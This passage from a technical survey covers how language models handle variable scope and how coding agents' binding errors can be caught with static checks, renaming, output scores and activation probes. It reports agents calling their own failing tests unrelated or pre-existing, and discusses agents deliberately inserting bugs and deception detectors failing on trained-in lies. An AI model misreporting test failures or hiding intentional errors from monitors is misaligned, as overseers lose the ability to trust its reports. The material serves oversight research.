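A model that makes scope errors might still recognise them in code it is given. The variable-misuse task, which is older than today's large language models, tests whether a model can recognise a wrong variable. Researchers replace one use of a variable with another variable that is in scope, as in `return width * width`, and the model has to find the replacement. Troshin and Chirkova looked for the same information in a model's activations, using the probes for swapped variables described earlier.

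The task provides limited evidence about how models handle scope, because both variables are visible and the scope rules allow either. A model could resolve every name correctly and still miss the error because it doesn't know what the function should compute. It could also find the error without tracing any name to its definition, because areas are usually a width times a height. The task tests name resolution only if the right choice depends on which of two definitions a name refers to.

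*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect undeclared variables, among other errors. It gave models the full grammar and rules of a small C-like language. The models had to decide whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it broke. The test used 491 valid programs and five faulty versions of each, one of which used an undeclared variable. The other faults were division by zero, taking a remainder with a zero divisor, and `break` or `continue` outside a loop.

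The table shows overall accuracy for several models under the language's standard rules. The human-written programs have a median length of 19 lines, and the automatically generated ones have a median of 786.

| Model | Written by people | Generated automatically |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98% | 90% |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning step by step | 97% | 77% |
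| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, answering directly | 55% | 17% |
| Random guessing | 18% | 17% |

Good open models recognise these errors almost perfectly in short programs but less reliably in long ones. In the long programs, undeclared variables were among the errors the three strongest models missed most often. When Marinov and colleagues replaced the language's operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols, the models became worse at detecting a misplaced `break` or `continue` than at detecting an undeclared variable. This makes sense, because the variable names did not change.

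The researchers call the error "variable use before declare", but they create it by inserting a name that the program never declares. In one example, `a + b` becomes `y + b`, and `y` appears nowhere else. A model can detect this by searching for a declaration of `y`, without considering order or scope. A stricter test would declare `y` after its use or inside a different function, so that a declaration exists but doesn't apply. The second option would require a different language, because this one has no functions.

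### Separating scope errors from other mistakes

Many undeclared names have a simpler explanation than a failure to resolve them. In one of GPT-4.1-mini's C++ programs, the model used `uint32_t`, a standard integer type, correctly, but the compiler rejected it because the program was missing the line that includes the file defining it. `MOD` and `PeriodicBC` are similar, since in each case the model probably used the name as if a familiar definition already existed. None of these names had competing definitions that the model could have confused.

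Written reasoning affects these errors differently, which also suggests that they have different causes. When Nogueira and colleagues had the models reason step by step before writing C++, missing imports fell from 3,795 to about 2,400. Undeclared functions rose from 454 to about 740, perhaps because the models planned more elaborate programs. Undeclared variables stayed at about 400.

A use outside a variable's scope is more informative, because the variable exists but the code uses it where it isn't visible. The cause may still be an omitted declaration in an outer scope. In the `count` example, the intended variable is obvious and the mistake concerns Python's rule about assignments inside functions. In JavaScript, the same assignment would change the outer variable. A model that often makes this error in Python may be applying another language's scope rules. Giving it the same task in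 both languages could test this.

A model can use the wrong in-scope variable because it misread the request or, as Shen and colleagues' example of `mean` showed, because a name is misleading. The error is good evidence about name resolution if it occurs only when two variables share a name. Suppose a file sets `rate = 3` at the top, and a model has to write a function `f(rate)` that adds the file's rate to its argument. The obvious code, `return rate + rate`, gives 20 for `f(10)` instead of 13 because both uses refer to the parameter. A correct solution has to reach the outer variable another way, such as by first saving it under a second name. In a control version, the variable at the top is called `base`, and `return rate + base` is correct. A model that succeeds only in the control version can add the two numbers but doesn't account for shadowing.

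A renaming task can also distinguish between the explanations. In the original `rate` program from the first section, an agent could be asked to rename only the top-level variable to `default_rate`, and the lines it changed would show how it chose them.

| Lines changed | Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 11, 3 | It followed scope |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 11, 3 | It replaced every matching name |
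| 1, 3 and 5 | 4, 3 | It linked the use inside `f` to line 1 |
| 1 only | Error in `g` | It stopped early or missed the use |

Replacing every matching name also renames the parameter, which the task didn't ask for, but the program still prints the right numbers. Output tests can't detect this, so one has to compare the agent's edits with those an editor's rename command would make.

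## Detecting binding errors in coding agents

A person or program overseeing a coding agent has to decide which of the agent's changes to accept. The least demanding checks for binding errors use only the code. Others give the model the same task again with the names changed, and the most demanding read the model's activations while it works.

| Check | What it needs | What it adds | What it can miss |
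|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The code | Undefined names, and uses that now refer to a different definition | A wrong variable in newly written code |
| Tests | Code that runs, and good tests | Wrong output from any cause | Cases that no test covers |
| Asking again after consistent renaming | A second run of the model | Answers that depend on names | Mistakes the model makes under any names |
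| Output probabilities | The model's scores for possible answers | Signs that another answer was close | Confident mistakes |
| Activations | The model's weights and a trained probe | Cases where the probe and the answer disagree | Anything the probe can't read |

### Checking the code and running it

For most code, a parser can find which definition a use refers to without the model's activations. A useful check is to resolve every name before and after an edit and list the uses whose definition has changed. The list would include the incomplete rename from the previous section, which a linter misses. It would also include changes the task called for, so somebody still has to separate those from the errors.

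Tests can catch a wrong variable in new code, which has no earlier version to compare against. However, which faults stop a program depends on the language. Nogueira and colleagues point out that when arithmetic involves numbers too large for their type, the program stops in some languages and silently gives a wrong result in others.

Tests that the agent writes itself are a weak safeguard. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents extended software in stages, and hidden tests scored each stage. The agents' own test results poorly predicted whether the hidden tests would pass. In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests still failing, the agent said the failure was unrelated or had been there before.

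The benchmark covers all kinds of errors, but the problem should be at least as bad for scope errors. An agent that has linked `rate` to the wrong definition will probably write a test that checks for the wrong number.

### Asking again under other names

Suppose an agent has to change a function whose parameter `total` hides a top-level `total`. A tool could rename the parameter to `v1` and the top-level variable to `v2`, ask for the same change in a fresh session, then restore the original names. If the two edited versions give different results on the same inputs, at least one is wrong or the request was ambiguous. The tool has to compare the programs' behavior rather than their text, because most changes can be written correctly in many ways.

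This check can expose a wrong variable that no linter reports and no existing test covers. It also suggests the names as a cause, because only they differ between the two requests. But the second run takes as much compute as the first, and some alarms would be false because uninformative names can lead to errors, as the renaming tests showed. The check also misses any mistake the agent makes in both runs. Nobody seems to have measured how many scope errors it would find in agents' work.

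### When a probe disagrees with the answer

Unlike the other checks, activations could show that the right binding was available inside the model when it gave a wrong answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for such cases in 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In each trial, the prompt listed eight pairs of an entity and a one-word task, such as `lamp: fold`, followed by 64 random tokens and a request for one entity's task. The team drew new pairs for every trial, so a model couldn't know the answer from training.

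The researchers used 200 trials to fit linear probes at the last token, another 200 to choose a layer, and another 200 to test the probes, and repeated this three times per model. On trials that the model got wrong, the probe's average accuracy in identifying the right one of the eight tasks was 0.321, compared with 0.125 by chance. This average covers 14 of the 16 models, because the other two made too few errors to measure.

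A probe could beat the baseline without reading a binding by picking up the latest task in the list or one that stood out. To test for this, the team kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe whose output didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight. The actual probes' outputs changed with the question, and their accuracy was 0.371 above the baseline on average.

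The probe's accuracy on errors varied widely across models. It was right on 65 percent of OPT 1.3B's errors, but on only 14 percent of those made by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the only model in the set that specialises in code.

To flag likely errors, the team combined the probe's confidence *p* with whether it agrees with the model:

*c* = *p* · (2 · [probe = output] − 1)

The square bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so *c* is *p* when they match and −*p* when they don't. Suppose the prompt contains `lamp: fold` and asks about the lamp.

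| Model's answer | Probe's answer | *p* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| paint | fold | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| paint | fold | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| fold | fold | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| fold | fold | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An overseer would review the answers with the lowest scores first. The score needs its sign because the probe's confidence is 0.9 in both the top and bottom rows, but only the bottom answer is correct. The score fails if the probe is wrong. If the model and the probe both choose "paint" with high confidence, the error looks safe. If only the probe chooses "paint" with high confidence, a correct answer looks suspicious.

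Ravulapalli and colleagues call this a signed disagreement score. They compared it with three measures that use only the model's output probabilities. The table shows its average AUROC advantage over them in separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Compared with | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence (the gap between its two highest scores) | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
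| Self-consistency (how often 16 sampled answers agree) | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Predictive entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

Predictive entropy is −Σ *p* log *p* over the probabilities the model gives to all 25 possible tasks, and is high when the model spreads its probability widely. The signed score does not clearly beat entropy, so on this task an overseer could do about as well without access to activations. On DeepSeek-Coder, the signed score did worse than all three alternatives, and was 0.117 below entropy. The probe's confidence without the sign was no better than the model's own confidence.

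Self-consistency is the closest measured substitute for asking again, though not a very close one. All 16 samples came from the same probabilities for the same prompt, so they could add little information beyond those probabilities. Renaming changes the input, so it may expose mistakes that the model makes confidently every time it sees the original names.

### Steering the model towards the probe's answer

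If the probe has the right answer, the model might be able to use it. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this on eight models, with six pairs per trial and 256 tokens of code-like filler. When the probe and the model disagreed, they changed the vector *h* at the last token:

*h* + α · ‖*h*‖ · (μ_probe − μ_output) / ‖μ_probe − μ_output‖

Each μ is the average activation for one task, so the change points from the model's answer to the probe's. With α = 0.5, the change is half as long as *h*. The procedure does not use the correct answer.

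Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 0.168 on average. The gains were largest for models that often failed, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers kept | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 93% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 64% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 86% | 10% |
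| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 94% | 52% |

Steering also made some correct answers wrong. Out of every 100 questions to Qwen2.5 1.5B, it corrected about 21 answers and made about 12 wrong. For Qwen2.5 14B, which was already accurate, it corrected about six and made about five wrong. A strong coding agent is more like the 14B model, so the average gain is weak evidence of how steering would affect it.

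Random changes of the same length repaired far fewer errors, between 2 and 18 percent, so the direction of the change matters. But even when the team steered towards the correct answer, they repaired only 18 percent of DeepSeek-Coder's errors, so a better probe would not have been enough to repair most of them.

The team also tried writing the probe's answer into the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models, and DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose from 27.9 to 68.7 percent. These gains are hard to reconcile with the main results, because a probe that is right on 14 percent of the model's errors can supply the right answer to only about ten more questions in a hundred. The two experiments read different layers, which may explain part of the difference, but the team kept no records of individual trials from the prompt experiment.

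### Overwritten and scoped bindings

All of these pairs stay valid from the moment the prompt states them. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried two variants closer to code. In one, a later instruction overwrites a pair, much as an assignment replaces a variable's value. In the other, a pair holds only within a stated region, much as a local variable exists only inside its function.

When Pythia 1.4B made errors, probe accuracy was 0.307 for overwritten pairs and 0.284 for scoped ones. The team describes both as close to the baseline, which would be 0.25 if the trials had four pairs. On ordinary pairs, the same model had been one of the easiest to read, with probe accuracy of 0.639 against a baseline of 0.125. The model's errors on overwritten pairs don't seem to come from confusion about the rule, since its accuracy was 22.1 percent when the prompt explained that later instructions overwrite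 earlier ones and 24.9 percent when it didn't.

These results are for only one small model, and the scopes are regions described in a prompt, not nested functions. Still, they are the most relevant results here for code, and they suggest that a probe that reads simple pairs well may fail where a program needs name resolution. The last token may also be a poor place to look for some of this information. Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, like CodeLlama, keeps no updated record of every box's contents at that token, although probes could usually read the contents of the box named in the question.

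### A probe can be right without knowing more than the output

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed up with tests in which six models had to track a variable's value through a Python program. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as the baseline. However, the probe did not beat the model's own output scores for any of the six models. The value the probe recovered was the model's second choice in 29 to 41 percent of cases. An overseer who can see the output scores may therefore gain nothing from the probe.

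If a probe recovers the right answer when the model gets it wrong, that doesn't prove that the model discarded information. For example, suppose the right answer *Z* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the activation *R* equals *Z*, and the model's scores for the answers 0 and 1 are 0 and *Z* − 2. A probe can read *Z* from *R*, while the model always answers 0 because *Z* − 2 is negative, but the model's score for 1 still depends on *Z*.

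| Right answer *Z* | Activation *R* | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0, correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0, wrong |

A probe on *R* is right every time the model is wrong. But the score for 1 also reveals the right answer, since it is −2 in one case and −1 in the other. The output scores therefore still contain the information, which is lost only when the model picks the higher score.

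In general, if *S* is the full set of scores and *Ẑ* is the model's answer, the remaining uncertainty *H* about *Z* satisfies

*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*)

In the example, the first two are zero and the last is one bit. Showing that information disappears between the activation and the scores requires comparing a probe on *R* with an equally well-trained probe on *S*, not just with the model's final answer.

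Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia 1.4B and found no advantage for the activations. The classifier using the scores was right on 18.1 percent of the errors, and the one using the activation was right on 14.0 percent. With only 20 training examples per answer, the test could have missed a modest difference.

Results on other programs were weaker. For four code models given real Python functions, the probe's accuracy on a variable's final value was only 0.9 to 1.2 times the baseline. Many of those values also appear in the prompt, so a probe can succeed by using the prompt text alone. On the boxes task, probes recovered a box's initial contents in 54 to 87 percent of cases, but its contents after the changes in at most 29 percent. On CRUXEval, the models made only 7 to 12 errors, too few to draw a conclusion.

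In 11,583 attempts to repair software, coding agents found 81 percent of the files that needed changing when they succeeded and 68 percent when they failed. They edited 74 percent of the necessary files when they succeeded but only 55 percent when they failed. In 27 percent of the failures, the agent opened a necessary file and never edited it. This resembles a model that has the right binding but doesn't use it, though Ravulapalli and Chadha stress that no experiment links the two.

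### Reading out a list of facts

The probes described so far can be used to answer one question at a time. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead extract a list of facts from the model's activations, such as "Greg is a nurse" and "Laura is a physicist". They tested the method on Tulu 2 13B with texts that give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

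One set of probes identifies the names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. To work out which of them go together, the method compares the binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt had described earlier. The team found the relevant part of the activations in four steps:

1. Take a text with two pairs and move both sets of tags to their midpoint, so the model can no longer tell which person goes with which country.
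2. Add a small vector *x* to one person's activation and *y* to one country's.
3. Measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability the model gives to the correct answers. It is 0.5 without the added vectors, and rises if *x* and *y* restore the match.
4. Calculate how *x* and *y* jointly affect *F*, using the second derivative, and keep the 50 strongest of 5,120 dimensions.

Each country, occupation or food then goes to the person whose activation is most similar in those dimensions.

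The team built the probes on simple sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The scores below measure how much the facts extracted by the probes overlap with the true facts, with 1 being a perfect match. In the last two rows, something in the prompt or the training makes the model answer wrongly.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
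| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish, after training to give wrong answers in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The overlap measure gives partial credit, and the probes extracted all six facts correctly from only 55 percent of the stories and 26 percent of the translations. Still, the last two rows show that a model can represent a text fairly accurately while giving false answers about it. When a text gave people jobs that went against gender stereotypes, both the probes and the model's answers became less accurate, though the probes' accuracy fell less.

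A version for code could list links such as "the `rate` on line 5 refers to line 1". Because a parser can produce the correct list, an overseer could automatically check where the model's list differs, perhaps before the agent has edited anything. The current method is far from able to do this. It had trouble separating the second and third person in a text with three people, and its similarity measure partly reflects order. In code, only the tags could separate two variables called `rate`.

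### Predicting whether an agent's code will work

Other probes predict whether code is correct rather than how its variables are bound. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 22,714 runs on real software tasks by agents based on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. It trained linear probes to predict whether the program in its current state passes all its tests. The best AUROC was 0.83. Probes trained on one set of tasks scored between 0.63 and 0.78 when predicting full or partial success on another, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

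The probes could also predict the result of later edits, performing above chance about 25 steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUROC fell over that distance from about 0.77 to 0.55 on one set of tasks and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. Silva and colleagues interpret this as the agent representing code it hasn't written yet, but there are simpler explanations. The label changes only when the agent makes an edit, and the median run had only two edits in 52 steps, so the label 25 steps ahead is often the same as the current one. The probes may also be detecting that a task looks hard.

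The results in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) support the second explanation. Di Cicco probed a four-billion-parameter model on 444 programming problems before it had written any code. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether the code would be correct was 0.881, and 0.842 after removing the effect of prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. Since no program existed yet, the probe must be detecting something about the problem, or about how well the model can handle it. This could help an overseer decide which tasks need closer review, but it can't locate an error.

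The accuracy of probes that compare finished programs depends on how researchers build the probes. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) tested 576 configurations on four models. The task was to pick the correct program from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. No configuration was best everywhere. With the configuration that worked best on the BigCodeBench benchmark, Mistral 7B picked correctly 73.5 percent of the time when the training examples came from the same benchmark, but only 36.3 percent when they came from another.

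Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a probe on pairs of programs that differ by a single bug. Some of these bugs replaced one variable with another, as in `a = b` becoming `a = c`. On BigCodeBench, the probe separated such pairs well, but it didn't help to choose among programs that models had written. Success on artificial wrong-variable errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch natural ones.

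Two other studies differ on how much internal signals add. In *CodeTD* (2026), a classifier that uses the shape of attention maps detected incorrect code across several models and benchmarks. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) examined six diffusion models, which refine a whole program repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Probes could detect correctness in all six but did not consistently outperform the models' confidence, and steering did not reliably help. The gains from steering in *Legible Failures* may therefore depend on its simple task, where each answer is one word and the probe can identify the right one.

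### Mistakes and deliberate errors

An agent that writes `return width * width` may have confused two variables or may be introducing a bug on purpose. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. They distinguish it from being wrong and from stating a known falsehood without meaning to deceive. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive, which makes any deception detector hard to test.

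A binding probe doesn't show why an agent wrote the wrong variable. If the probe reads `height` where the agent writes `width`, the agent may have failed to use information it had, as the models in *Legible Failures* apparently did, or it may have known the right variable and avoided it. In the results from Feng and colleagues, a model following an instruction in its prompt and a model with altered training both represented the facts accurately but gave false answers.

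Agreement between the probe and the agent's output doesn't rule out an error either. If an agent plans to write the wrong variable, the activations just before it does so may mainly represent that choice. The probe would then agree with the output, and the signed score would be high. None of the evidence here shows that a binding probe can reveal intent.

Dishonesty detectors are a separate tool with their own training data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to recognise statements that a model believes to be false, but these probes aren't meant to detect deceptive intent. Accuracy also depends on how the model came to lie. In *Did you lie?* (2026), detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts induced the lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 when training did, where 0.50 is chance.

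### Access and upkeep

All the probing studies above used models with public weights. Users of a commercial API usually can't read the model's activations, so only the developer could run such a probe. Output probabilities are sometimes available, which makes entropy the more practical signal for outsiders, at least for short answers. Entropy is harder to interpret in a long edit, because probability also spreads over different ways to write the same correct code.

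Probes can also become outdated when a model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, private information and two other properties on two models, then updated the models without changing the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3 percent of cases when the weights were stored at lower precision, but in 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, probes for private information were about seven times as likely to drop this much as probes for refusals, so one can't assume that a binding probe would be stable.

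Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by realigning the new activations with the old ones without any labelled examples, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a similar problem with binding probes while a model trained on coding tasks. A probe fitted at the start fell from 86.4 to 71.4 percent accuracy, while probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79.2 percent. Steering also needs rechecking, because in Pythia 1.4B it slightly lowered overall accuracy at an early stage of training but more than doubled it at the end.

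A binding probe should at least be cheaper to recheck than most others, because a parser can label the test programs.
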